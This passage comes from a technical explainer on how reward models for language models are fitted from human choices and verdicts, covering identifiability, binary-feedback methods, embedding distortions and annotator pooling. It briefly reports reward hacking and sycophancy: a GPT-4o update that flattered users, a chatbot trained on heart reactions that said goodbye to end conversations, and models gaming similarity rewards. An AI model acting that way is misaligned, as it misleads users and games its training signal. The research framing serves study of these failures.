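where *n* is the number of pairs, *d* is the number of features, β measures the smoothness of the reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is higher when one-sided pairs are rarer. With β = 2, α = 1 and two features, ten times as many labels make this term 4.6 times smaller. With 2,048 features, they reduce it by less than half a percent. Real embeddings may vary in far fewer directions than they have features, which would help, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

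As with pass rates, errors in choice probabilities matter more near 0 and 1. An error of one percentage point changes the reward difference by 0.04 when people are evenly split and by about 0.5 when 98% agree. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

### Is the order enough?

Sun and colleagues also argue that developers don't need the Bradley-Terry model, because optimisation only needs a reward that ranks responses correctly, and any monotone transformation of the true reward does that. The argument holds for choosing the best of several samples, but not for ordinary training with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, where the spacing of rewards affects the policy.

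They also prove that a model which agrees with annotators will mostly agree with the true order, but only under strict conditions. With each of the three error terms in the result set to 5%, a model must match the annotators' labels on at least 99.75% of pairs to be guaranteed to order at least 70% of pairs correctly. No model can predict random mistakes, so the annotators would have to be almost free of error. In the paper's simulations, the annotators err on 5% to 38% of pairs, which the researchers consider realistic for people.

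One proposed alternative to Bradley-Terry splits each pair into two examples. The preferred response gets the label 1 and the other gets 0. Any standard classifier can learn to predict these labels, and its log-odds for the label 1 serve as the reward.

This score estimates how often a response beats a randomly chosen opponent. Suppose half of the opponents have a reward of −2 and half have a reward of 2. Responses with rewards of 0, 2 and 4 would win 50%, 74% and 94% of the time, so their log-odds would be 0, 1.05 and 2.74. The log-odds preserve the order of the rewards, but the two equal steps between rewards become steps of 1.05 and 1.69. A different mix of opponents would change the distortion.

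Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used six language models to write responses to prompts from two public datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the "true" quality, and a simulated annotator chose between responses with logistic noise. The researchers trained each reward model on 5,000 to 40,000 choices, then used it to pick the best of 500 new responses per prompt and checked the true quality of the pick.

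The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as labels became noisier, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the longer version of the paper, comparing responses to different prompts also improved the results, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality.

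The labels in these experiments were simulated. They had the same format as human choices, but their noise had exactly the form that the theory assumes and was the same for every response. Picking the best of 500 responses also tests only the order of the scores. The experiments therefore support using the classifier to rank responses, but they don't show that either method gets the distances between scores right.

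### Thumbs up, thumbs down and the cutoff

Some methods learn from verdicts without a separate reward model. They build on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on choices by reading a reward off the policy itself. For a response *y*, this implicit reward is

*r*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)),

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting policy and β is now the strength of the penalty. A response has a positive reward if training has made it more likely. The full formula from the previous section also contains β log *Z*, which cancels in a choice between two responses to the same prompt.

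A thumbs-up involves no second response, so something has to play the part of the cutoff. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), a method that Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) describe in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, uses the penalty

−log σ(*r* − δ) for a thumbs-up, and −log σ(δ − *r*) for a thumbs-down.

This is the model for single verdicts with a logistic curve, and δ stands where the cutoff stood. Jung and colleagues call it a reward shift and arrive at it differently. They take one thumbs-up response and one thumbs-down response to the same prompt, and write *u* for *r*<sub>up</sub> − δ and *v* for δ − *r*<sub>down</sub>. The two penalties add up to

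log(1 + e<sup>−*u*</sup> + e<sup>−*v*</sup> + e<sup>−(*u*+*v*)</sup>).

The DPO penalty for choosing the first response over the second is log(1 + e<sup>−(*u*+*v*)</sup>), which is always smaller than the verdict penalty. Reducing the verdict penalty therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO penalty. The gap between them comes from the terms e<sup>−*u*</sup> + e<sup>−*v*</sup>. For fixed rewards, it is smallest when *u* = *v*, which puts δ halfway between the two rewards. With rewards of 5 and 3, the DPO penalty is 0.13, while the verdict penalty is 3.06 with δ at 0 and 0.63 with δ at 4.

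In practice, BCO sets δ to the midpoint between the average rewards of thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. We can read this as an estimate of the cutoff. If rewards follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, and the groups are equally large, a response at the midpoint has an even chance of a thumbs-up. If the groups differ in size, the midpoint differs from the actual rater's cutoff. For example, if the averages are 1 and −1, the standard deviation is 1, and 90% of the labels are thumbs-up, the chance of a thumbs-up is 90% at the midpoint and falls to even at a reward of −1.1. BCO averages its penalty over each group separately, as if thumbs-up and thumbs-down were equally common, so its δ estimates the cutoff for a balanced version of the data.

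Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) came slightly earlier and takes its cutoff from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO compares each response with what the policy typically produces. Its reference point is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current and starting policies, which equals the average log-ratio log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) of the policy's own responses. Sampling new responses to measure this would be slow, so KTO matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. This calculation doesn't use the labels, so KTO assumes where the cutoff lies, whereas BCO estimates it from the labels.

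Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training a model without the reference point lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 53.5% to 49.5%. Using GPT-4 as the judge, Jung and colleagues likewise found that a plain classifier did worse than DPO and that adding the shift closed most or all of the gap.

δ can also be hard to estimate when the labels are unbalanced. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that BCO's reference point drifts towards whichever kind of label is more common, and they keep a separate running average for each kind. They labelled text by who wrote it rather than by anyone's judgment of it, treating a user's past writing as thumbs-up and other people's writing as thumbs-down.

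### One cutoff for every prompt

KTO and BCO use the same reference point δ for all prompts, so the β log *Z* missing from the implicit reward matters. In an example with β = 1 and a judge whose cutoff is 0, two prompts each have two equally likely answers. The first prompt's answers have true rewards of 2 and 1, so the judge usually accepts both, while the second prompt's have true rewards of −1 and −2, so the judge usually rejects both. After ordinary training with the true rewards, the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62 for both prompts. No single δ can reproduce the judge's verdicts, because a policy can't make every answer to a prompt more likely.

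If a judge has a fixed cutoff τ, the equivalent cutoff on the implicit reward scale is τ − β log *Z*, which varies by prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a closely related result, that choices between responses can't determine how far each response lies from a fixed reference point, because they leave a constant undetermined for each prompt. They suggest this may be one reason KTO often does better than DPO.

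If a model writes well and programs badly, most thumbs-up labels will come from writing tasks and most thumbs-down labels from programming. A classifier trained on these labels could then learn to favour writing tasks. BCO, the method from Jung and colleagues, corrects for this by reweighting the thumbs-down examples. It uses a small embedding model to estimate how likely each prompt is to belong to the thumbs-up data. If that probability is 20%, a thumbs-down on the prompt gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

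Few of these experiments used binary labels that people had given directly. Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly split existing preference pairs, labelling the preferred response good and the other bad, a method they call naive. Even if both responses were poor, one was labelled good, so the results don't show whether KTO can recover a rater's actual cutoff. They also tried keeping only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a dataset of human rankings. The resulting model beat reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full pairs, a difference within the margin of error. Jung and colleagues derived binary labels from GPT-4's scores, counting a 5 as thumbs-up and anything lower as thumbs-down. The same mathematics applies to human labels, but a fixed threshold on one AI judge's scores is much more consistent than the cutoffs of many users.

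### Similarity to a reference answer as the reward

Some rewards come from an embedding but involve no human labels. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, has a stronger language model answer each prompt and rewards a weaker one for giving a similar answer. A fixed embedding model converts both answers into vectors. The reward is

max(0, cos)<sup>α</sup>,

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors and α is a number of at least 1 that the developer chooses.

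This scale has a definite zero and unit, since 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, but the developer sets the spacing through the exponent α. When α is 1, answers with cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 have gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, the second twice the first. When α is 4, their rewards are 0.66, 0.41 and 0.13, and the gaps are nearly equal. A score head would learn from labels which features people care about and how much. Cosine similarity uses whatever feature weighting the embedding model has, and there are no verdicts to check α against.

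Plashchinsky tested the method on small GPT-2 models with five simple tasks, such as naming the opposite of an adjective or copying a sentence. When only exactly correct answers earned a reward of 1 and all others earned 0, the average reward stayed near zero through 100,000 attempts. The similarity reward rose on all five tasks, reaching 0.7 to 0.8 for opposites. This shows that partial credit helps a weak model start learning, but the higher scores don't establish that the model became more accurate, because the two rewards are on different scales and a close miss scores well only on similarity. Plashchinsky acknowledges that models may exploit the reward with generic answers and that the trained model inherits its teacher's mistakes.

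A continuous score can also come from an AI judge's output probabilities or internal activations. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked language models whether a response was good and used the probability of the word "yes" as its score. Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and they correlated less well with graded ratings than other scores did. Linear score heads on the judges' internal activations recovered useful information when the output probabilities were poor. A single AI judge's probability of "yes" can't replace a human pass rate, because it doesn't measure the share of people who would say yes.

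### User reactions in deployed systems

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. OpenAI does not explain how it converted these ratings into a numerical reward. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, and that user feedback probably contributed because it can favour agreeable answers. Its trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

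*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a much more detailed account from Meta, uses the heart emoji, or Love Reaction, that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers chose it partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active a week later. The reward model is an eight-billion-parameter language model with the usual score head. It reads up to ten turns of conversation and predicts whether the latest response received a heart.

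Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. The researchers trained on a million examples and raised the share of hearts to 10%, which multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 and so adds about 4.7 to every log-odds score. The differences between scores stay the same, but the zero point depends on how the researchers mixed the data.

Missing hearts are harder to interpret. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that clicks and similar signals provide no definite negatives, and that some responses are more likely than others to draw any reaction. A person who leaves no heart may dislike the answer, or may like it and not bother to press and hold the message. The cutoff is therefore the point at which someone bothers to react, and the latent scale measures how strongly a response prompts people to leave a heart. In Meta's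 data, hearts clustered in emotional conversations and often marked a friendly goodbye. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

Han and colleagues then trained a larger model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, each on its own prompts. They gave the hearts reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and tested each of the three versions on at least a million prompts from real users.

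| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from 0.1% to about 0.13% of messages. Both models trained on hearts also generated about half as many follow-up questions. The model with the higher weight sometimes responded to users' unclear messages with a goodbye, turn after turn.

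In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. A reward model that shares evidence between similar responses will therefore score a farewell highly even when nobody wants to end the conversation. Before the chatbot was trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the real heart rates of ten versions of the chatbot. But none of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so they gave little evidence of how the score would behave once one was.

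## What distortions does the embedding add?

An embedding lets a label on one response count as evidence about others, but it also determines which responses must get similar scores. This can distort the reward scale even if the labels are accurate and the link function is right.

### False ties and cycles

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's error into two parts. Suppose a share *p* of annotators prefer response A to response B. The embedding may give A the same vector as some other responses, and likewise for B. Let *p̃* be the average of *p* over all the pairs that the embedding can't tell apart from A and B. For any reward *r* computed from the embedding,

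excess loss = average of D(*p*, *p̃*) + average of D(*p̃*, σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)).

The excess loss is the Bradley-Terry penalty minus the penalty for predicting every *p* exactly. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two predicted shares,

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

which is zero only if they are equal. Dong and colleagues call the first part the embedding loss and the second the agreement cost.

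The split is exact because log(*p*/σ) equals log(*p*/*p̃*) + log(*p̃*/σ), where σ is the predicted share. The second logarithm is the same for all pairs that the embedding can't distinguish, so averaging over those pairs replaces the *p* that multiplies it with *p̃*.

Their example has three responses with two yes/no features: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 1). Two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the embedding contains only the first feature, A and C look identical and must get the same reward, although two thirds of annotators prefer C. If it contains both features, the reward model can give every response its own score, but no scores fit all three preferences. Each preference requires a score difference of log 2, or 0.69, so the three differences would add up to 2.08, but differences around a cycle must sum to zero.

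Under both embeddings, the best-fitting rewards are equal by symmetry, so the model predicts 50% where the true share is 67%.

| Embedding | Embedding loss per pair | Agreement cost per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The richer embedding turns one kind of error into the other without changing the total.

Inconsistent choices can also make the fitted order wrong even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which people slightly prefer A to both B and C but strongly prefer B to C. If 55% choose A over B, 55% choose A over C and 73% choose B over C, with equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are about 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. B ranks above A even though most people prefer A, because B's large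 win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

### Is a medium-sized embedding best?

Dong and colleagues tested the split on simulated choices and three sets of human judgments. In Jester, people rated jokes on a continuous scale, and the researchers derived choices by comparing the ratings. In Sushi, people ranked types of sushi, and the researchers converted the rankings into choice shares. Only in MT-Bench did people make direct choices, which were between chatbot responses. The researchers embedded the items with a pretrained language model and gave one score to each group of items that the embedding didn't distinguish.

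As the number of dimensions increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all three datasets. Dong and colleagues say that their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions in the simulation, Jester and Sushi, but only that this may be true for MT-Bench. The evidence is therefore weakest for the data most like those used in reward learning.

An intermediate optimum is also surprising. Suppose a richer embedding keeps all the information in a coarser one, and the score head can be any function. The head can then ignore the extra information and reproduce the old rewards, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. Dong and colleagues' theorem gives a lower bound on the loss, made up of two terms that move in opposite directions, but this doesn't imply that the best achievable loss has a minimum in the middle. (The theorem also excludes rewards whose predictions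 are more extreme than *p̃*, a limit that ordinary training doesn't impose.)

The higher totals at large dimensions therefore probably come from how the researchers obtained the scores. Their gradient descent used shrinking steps and may have stopped before reaching the best fit. In their tests of Direct Preference Optimization, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group, which doesn't guarantee the best scores for that embedding. A richer embedding could also do worse in practice because there are too few labels to fit it, but that is estimation error, not a conflict between annotators.

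The theorem assumes that the embeddings are nested, meaning that any two pairs that look the same in a higher dimension also look the same in a lower one. This holds if each step adds coordinates to a fixed representation. It may not hold when a developer switches to a larger language model or retrains the existing one, since the new embedding might merge responses that the old one separated. The number of dimensions is also a poor measure of what an embedding distinguishes. A single real number can give every response a different position, which would make the embedding loss zero, but a simple score head might still be unable to use the differences.

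Training the embedding and the reward together doesn't guarantee a good compromise either. Dong and colleagues simulated ten rounds of refitting the reward and then shifting the responses towards those with higher rewards, and the total excess loss increased.

Finding these distortions requires repeated human choices on the same pairs, because one label per pair is not enough to estimate *p*. A developer can look for false ties among pairs with similar embeddings. If 90% of people choose the same response but the reward model predicts about 50%, the embedding or the head has lost a difference that people see. To find distortion from forcing reward differences to agree with each other, the developer can check whether the differences estimated from human choices sum to zero around triples of responses.

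### Scores that grow without limit

When the features are flexible enough to fit every label, the logistic penalty has no finite optimum. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that a perfect fit is possible if the examples' feature vectors are linearly independent, because some set of weights then gives each example any chosen score, such as 1 for every yes and −1 for every no. A linear head with 2,048 features can therefore fit 2,048 choices perfectly, even if annotators chose at random, provided that the differences between the paired embeddings are linearly independent.

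The data are separable if the head can get every label right. Once it does, each doubling of its weights doubles every gap in reward and lowers the loss further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that late training then mostly makes the weights larger, while their direction changes slowly.

Take a single choice between two responses whose embeddings are one unit apart, and suppose no other data affect the reward gap *g* between them. Training raises *g* at a rate of 1 − σ(*g*). If *g* starts at 0, then

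*g* + e<sup>*g*</sup> = 1 + *t*,

where *t* is the learning rate times the number of small steps. A developer can instead keep *g* finite by adding a penalty on its square. The table shows what each approach does with the same label.

| How training limits the gap | Fitted gap | Predicted share choosing the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at *t* = 10 | 2.2 | 90% |
| Stop at *t* = 100 | 4.6 | 99% |
| Stop at *t* = 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% |
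| Penalty of 0.05*g*² | 1.6 | 84% |
| Penalty of 0.005*g*² | 3.4 | 97% |
| Penalty of 0.0005*g*² | 5.2 | 99.5% |

The true share could be 60% in every row. In an identified Bradley-Terry model, human inconsistency sets the unit of the scale, but here the developer's settings do. This affects policy training because, with a Kullback-Leibler penalty coefficient of 1, the gaps in the first three rows would multiply the policy's odds of giving the winner by about 9, 97 and 990.

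The spacing can lose its connection to human judgments too. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of a linear model's weights converges to the one that makes the smallest gap as large as possible relative to the size of the weights. This direction depends on the embeddings and on which item won each comparison, not on the share of people who would agree with each label. Convergence is very slow, so most training stops well before this limit. Soudry and colleagues also explain why further training can be useful even as the loss on new data increases. The model may order more new examples correctly while its probabilities become too extreme.

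Real datasets often have more labels than features, so a linear head may not fit them all, but one rare feature is enough to cause the problem. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. If the third response wins that comparison, which has a 27% chance of happening, its fitted reward goes to infinity and training would favour it despite its true reward of 0. The paper uses this example to explain why a reward model's loss on new data can start rising after a single pass through the training data. Its remedy gradually replaces the labels with the model's own predictions, which limits the effect of pairs that annotators rarely compared.

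Other remedies limit the scores directly. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) shows that a penalty on squared Bradley-Terry scores makes estimation possible even when some items are unconnected, but shrinks the scores towards zero. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a different penalty and proves that it gives a unique finite optimum. A stronger penalty would give smaller gaps between scores from the same labels, so a finite optimum isn't necessarily the correct one.

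Training the language model too can widen reward gaps by making the embeddings longer. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) identifies excessive variation in embedding length as the main reason reward models overfit. The paper's method restrains extreme scores by penalising batches whose rewards don't sum to zero. In one test, a policy trained with the resulting reward model wrote answers 40% shorter and won 7% more often on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark scored by an AI judge.

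Using an existing reward model's scores as training data can hide the problem. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, do this because, as they note, binary labels are insufficient for fitting a continuous distribution of rewards. The new distribution therefore takes its unit from the existing model. Before training, they remove the roughly 25% of pairs on which that model disagrees with the annotators. This may remove mistakes, and the method improved accuracy on benchmarks. But distances can be recovered from choices only because annotators disagree with each other, and the remaining labels look more consistent than the annotators were.

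A developer can check the unit by comparing predicted and actual choices on new pairs, which requires only one label per pair. If people choose the favoured response in only 75% of the pairs where the model predicts 90%, the reward gaps in that range are twice as large as they should be (2.2 instead of 1.1). Dividing all rewards by 2 would correct this if the error were the same everywhere. The developer can also refit the model with a different training length or penalty. If the gaps change a lot, the labels didn't set the unit.

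### Distant embeddings and larger gaps

The distance between two embeddings affects how quickly their rewards move apart. For a linear head, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of the update from one choice is

(1 − σ(*r*<sub>winner</sub> − *r*<sub>loser</sub>)) × ‖*h*<sub>winner</sub> − *h*<sub>loser</sub>‖,

where *h* is the embedding. The first factor is the prediction error and the second is the distance between the embeddings. A pair that is three times as far apart therefore causes an update three times as large for the same error.

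The effect on the pair's own reward gap is even stronger, because the gap is the weights multiplied by the difference between the embeddings. The change in the gap from one update therefore grows with the square of the distance, so it is nine times as large for a pair three times as far apart. If each pair has its own direction in the embedding and training stops at *t* = 10, a pair at distance 1 ends with a gap of 2.2 and a pair at distance 3 with a gap of 4.5. The predicted shares of people who agree with the label are 90% and 99%, though each pair has one label and people might agree equally often about both.

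Xie and colleagues derived only an upper bound on updates to the language model itself, and it assumes that the embedding changes smoothly, so they also measured the updates. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, updates were larger when the embeddings were further apart. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the most similar embeddings and the smallest updates. Many of these pairs contain one correct solution and one with a small but decisive error.

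Unequal updates distort the final scores when training stops early or the labels are separable. If the labels determine a finite optimum and training reaches it, a linear head ends up with the same scores however large each update was. Giving similar responses similar rewards is often reasonable, but not for two proofs that differ only by one wrong sign.

Xie and colleagues correct for distance by multiplying each pair's penalty by the ratio of the average distance to the pair's own distance. They tested this on two small language models and two public collections of preference pairs. Accuracy improved by 3 to 8 percentage points on the reasoning pairs and by 1 to 2 points on average. Reasoning accuracy did not improve when they measured distance with cosine similarity instead. A larger reward model also preferred the responses that the corrected models picked from up to 402 samples. These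 tests measure the order of responses and not the spacing of their scores, so they support only part of the argument.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the more similar a policy's representations of two responses were, the smaller the difference between the rewards a separate reward model gave them. This fits the view that scores follow the geometry of the embedding, but the reason may simply be that responses of different quality have different representations. The paper also found that representations were less similar on average in pairs with different human preference labels than in pairs with the same label.

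A developer can separate these explanations by grouping new pairs by embedding distance and comparing the model's predictions with human choices in each group. Suppose the model predicts that people will choose the favoured response 80% of the time in both close and distant pairs, but they choose it in 90% of the close pairs and 70% of the distant ones. The model then underestimates differences between similar responses and overestimates differences between dissimilar ones, so dividing all the rewards by one number wouldn't fix both errors.

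### Different scores for equally good answers

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the answers were correct, because the tournament included doubles as well as singles. Skywork V1, a popular model, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

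A continuous score almost never gives two different responses exactly the same value. Even when two answers are equally good, an annotator who has to pick one still labels it the winner, and with one label per pair, training pushes their scores apart.

Small score differences between equally good responses can have large effects under GRPO, because it ignores the scale of the rewards in each group. If eight responses to a prompt are equally good and their scores differ by only a few hundredths, the policy still learns whatever feature causes the differences.

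Viswanathan and colleagues analyse a simple model in which quality comes in distinct levels. Suppose good responses have a true quality of 1 and bad ones 0, and the reward model adds uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5. Every good response then scores higher than every bad one, but two equally good responses have an 81% chance of scoring more than 0.1 apart. Replacing each score with 1 if it is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise removes these false differences and keeps every correct one.

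This perfect result depends on the noise staying within half a level. If it ranged from −0.6 to 0.6, about 8% of good responses would fall below the cutoff. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that coarsening is still better on average when the noise follows a bell curve. Both proofs assume two levels of quality, a reward that rises linearly with quality, and equally large noise at each level. The researchers acknowledge that the last assumption probably fails in practice.

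The existence of levels is a strong assumption. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that people can perceive only a limited number of differences. In Thurstone's model, however, even a small difference in quality shifts the choice shares, for example to 52% and 48%. If quality is continuous, coarsening it into levels discards real differences within each level and creates a full step between two almost equal responses on opposite sides of a boundary.

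The practical method works without known levels. It scores each response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's internal units, and uses the variation to estimate the probability that two responses have nearly the same reward. It then groups responses so that this probability is high for every pair in a group, and numbers the groups in order. Because the noise comes from the reward model, the groups reflect how stable its scores are, not how consistently people judge. Numbering the groups also discards the distances between them.

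The researchers first tested the method on RewardBench 2 prompts with several correct answers. They counted two scores as equal if the difference was less than 10% of the range for the prompt.

| Reward model | Equally good pairs scored as equal, before and after | Good responses scored above bad ones, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42% → 53% | 99% → 97% |
| Skywork V2 | 45% → 50% | 98% → 96% |
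| GRM | 41% → 79% | 97% → 83% |
| ArmoRM | 35% → 56% | 93% → 85% |

The average of the two measures improved for every model. But on the benchmark's stricter test, which requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one, Skywork V1 fell from 99% to 75% and GRM from 83% to 35%.

A second experiment used reward models trained on pairs in which 80% or 90% of the choices favored following instructions and the rest favored hedging words such as "possibly". An automatic check determined which responses followed the instructions, so no human judgments were involved. With the 80% mixture and the original scores, the trained policy hedged more and more and became worse at following instructions. Grouping the scores greatly reduced this.

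They also trained an eight-billion-parameter model with four existing reward models and tested it on mathematics and instruction following. Grouping improved 10 of 24 results by more than one standard deviation and made no clear difference to the other 14. Some of these gains only reduced the accuracy lost in training. With GRM and a weak penalty, for example, grouping raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 39.5% to 45.9%, still below the 47.2% the model scored before training. One run with grouped Skywork V2 rewards also failed badly. Human labels may produce different spurious preferences from the ones in these tests, but continuous scores will still give equally good responses different scores.

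Paraphrasing answers is an easy way to check for these distortions. *reWordBench* (2025) rewrites the inputs to reward models in ways that preserve their meaning or the correct ranking, and finds that leading models become substantially less accurate. If the rewards for five rewordings of an answer span a range of 3, a gap of 2 between two other answers is weak evidence that they differ in quality. The developer should confirm with people that the rewordings are equally good, since wording can affect quality. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one set of difficult chat prompts in *reWordBench*.

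### When similarity is the reward

A reward based on cosine similarity to a reference answer depends on the embedding's geometry more directly than a fitted score head does. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for wording and one for correctness. The reference answer is at (2, 1), a wrong answer with the same wording is at (2, −1), and a correct answer with different wording is at (0.5, 1). The correct answer's cosine similarity to the reference is 0.80, and the wrong answer's is 0.60.

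Another encoder could represent the same information but make the wording coordinate twice as large. The wrong answer's similarity would then be 0.88 and the correct answer's 0.86, so the wrong answer would get the higher reward. A similarity reward has no weights to adjust for this change, but a linear head does. If fitted to enough human labels, the head would halve the weight on wording and give the same scores with either encoder. With few labels or a penalty on the weights, the correction would be incomplete.

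The reasoning pairs that Xie and colleagues examined suggest that this can matter in practice. If a correct program and one with a serious bug have very similar embeddings, a reward for resembling the correct program will also be high for the faulty one. Xie and colleagues computed distances from the internal layers of a language model, so an encoder built for comparing texts might separate the programs better.

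Plashchinsky acknowledges that the similarity reward inherits the encoder's biases and blind spots, but doesn't measure them. One result consistent with this concern comes from a task in which the model had to turn positive sentences into negative ones. Its average reward quickly rose to about 0.4 and stayed there, while its outputs became almost deterministic. Plashchinsky suggests that the model had found a family of negative rewrites that scored well and kept using them, but no human judged whether those rewrites were good. The experiments also used different encoders for single-word and full-sentence tasks, so rewards can't be compared between the two.

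A developer can test a similarity reward by scoring two kinds of answers to the same question. Some copy the reference's wording but contain a decisive error, while others are correct but worded differently. If people reject the first kind and accept the second, the reward should score the second kind higher. Repeating the test with another encoder would show whether the ranking depends on the encoder.

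## What happens when the reward model ignores who gave each label?

The usual reward-model loss uses a prompt, its responses and a label, but not who gave the label. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) describes this as dropping the annotator index. A thousand labels from one annotator therefore count the same as one label each from a thousand people. The fitted curve describes the average of many people's judgments, which generally has a different shape from any one person's curve.

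### How pooling compresses the scale

Suppose two raters label every response, and both follow a logistic curve with a discrimination of 1. The lenient rater's cutoff is −2 and the strict rater's is +2. If the scale's zero is the average cutoff, a response with a quality of 2 should score 2. The lenient rater passes it 98% of the time and the strict rater 50%, so the pooled pass rate is 74%. The log-odds of 74% are 1.05, about half the score the response should get.

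| True quality | Lenient rater | Strict rater | Pooled pass rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 99% | 73% | 86% | 1.83 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 94% | 2.74 |

The true steps all equal 1, but the fitted steps grow from 0.45 to 0.90. To see why, let *p*<sub>j</sub> be rater *j*'s chance of passing a response, and let *p̄* be the average over raters. A small increase in quality raises *p*<sub>j</sub> at the rate *p*<sub>j</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>). It raises the log-odds of the pooled pass rate at the rate

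average of *p*<sub>j</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>) / (*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) = 1 − Var(*p*<sub>j</sub>) / (*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)),

where Var is the variance between raters. If all raters have the same chance of saying yes, the rate is 1 and the fitted steps are correct. At a quality of 0, where the two raters pass 88% and 12%, the rate is 0.42. The pooled model treats the split as a sign that people are unsure, although each rater is fairly consistent.

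This compression affects the trained policy. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, the true scores would multiply the odds of a response with a true score of 2 over one with a score of 0 by 7.4, and the odds of a 4 over a 2 by the same amount. The pooled scores multiply these odds by 2.9 and 5.4, and changing the penalty coefficient can't correct both.

The distribution of the cutoffs determines how uneven the compression is. If the cutoffs follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and each rater's noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the pooled curve is also exactly normal, with a noise level of √(1 + *s*²). Every distance then shrinks by that factor, which is 2.2 when *s* is 2, so only the unit of the scale changes. Two distinct camps of raters, as in the table, also change the relative spacing.

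A reward model that ignores who gave each label can still rank responses in the right order, as long as each rater is equally likely to label any response. If strict doctors label the medical answers and lenient crowd workers label the jokes, an embedding-based model can learn to give medical answers lower scores. This error is roughly constant within a prompt, so it does little harm to training with a KL penalty, but it would matter to a developer who required responses to reach a minimum score. Asking raters to choose between two responses avoids the problem because a rater's cutoff applies equally to both and cancels out.

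### Careful and careless raters

A rater's discrimination, *a*, doesn't cancel in choices. Judgment noise sets the unit of the reward, so adding less consistent raters shrinks the fitted differences in reward, especially the large ones.

| True gap | All raters at *a* = 2 | Half at 2, half at 0.5 | Half at 2, half tossing coins |
|---|---|---|---|
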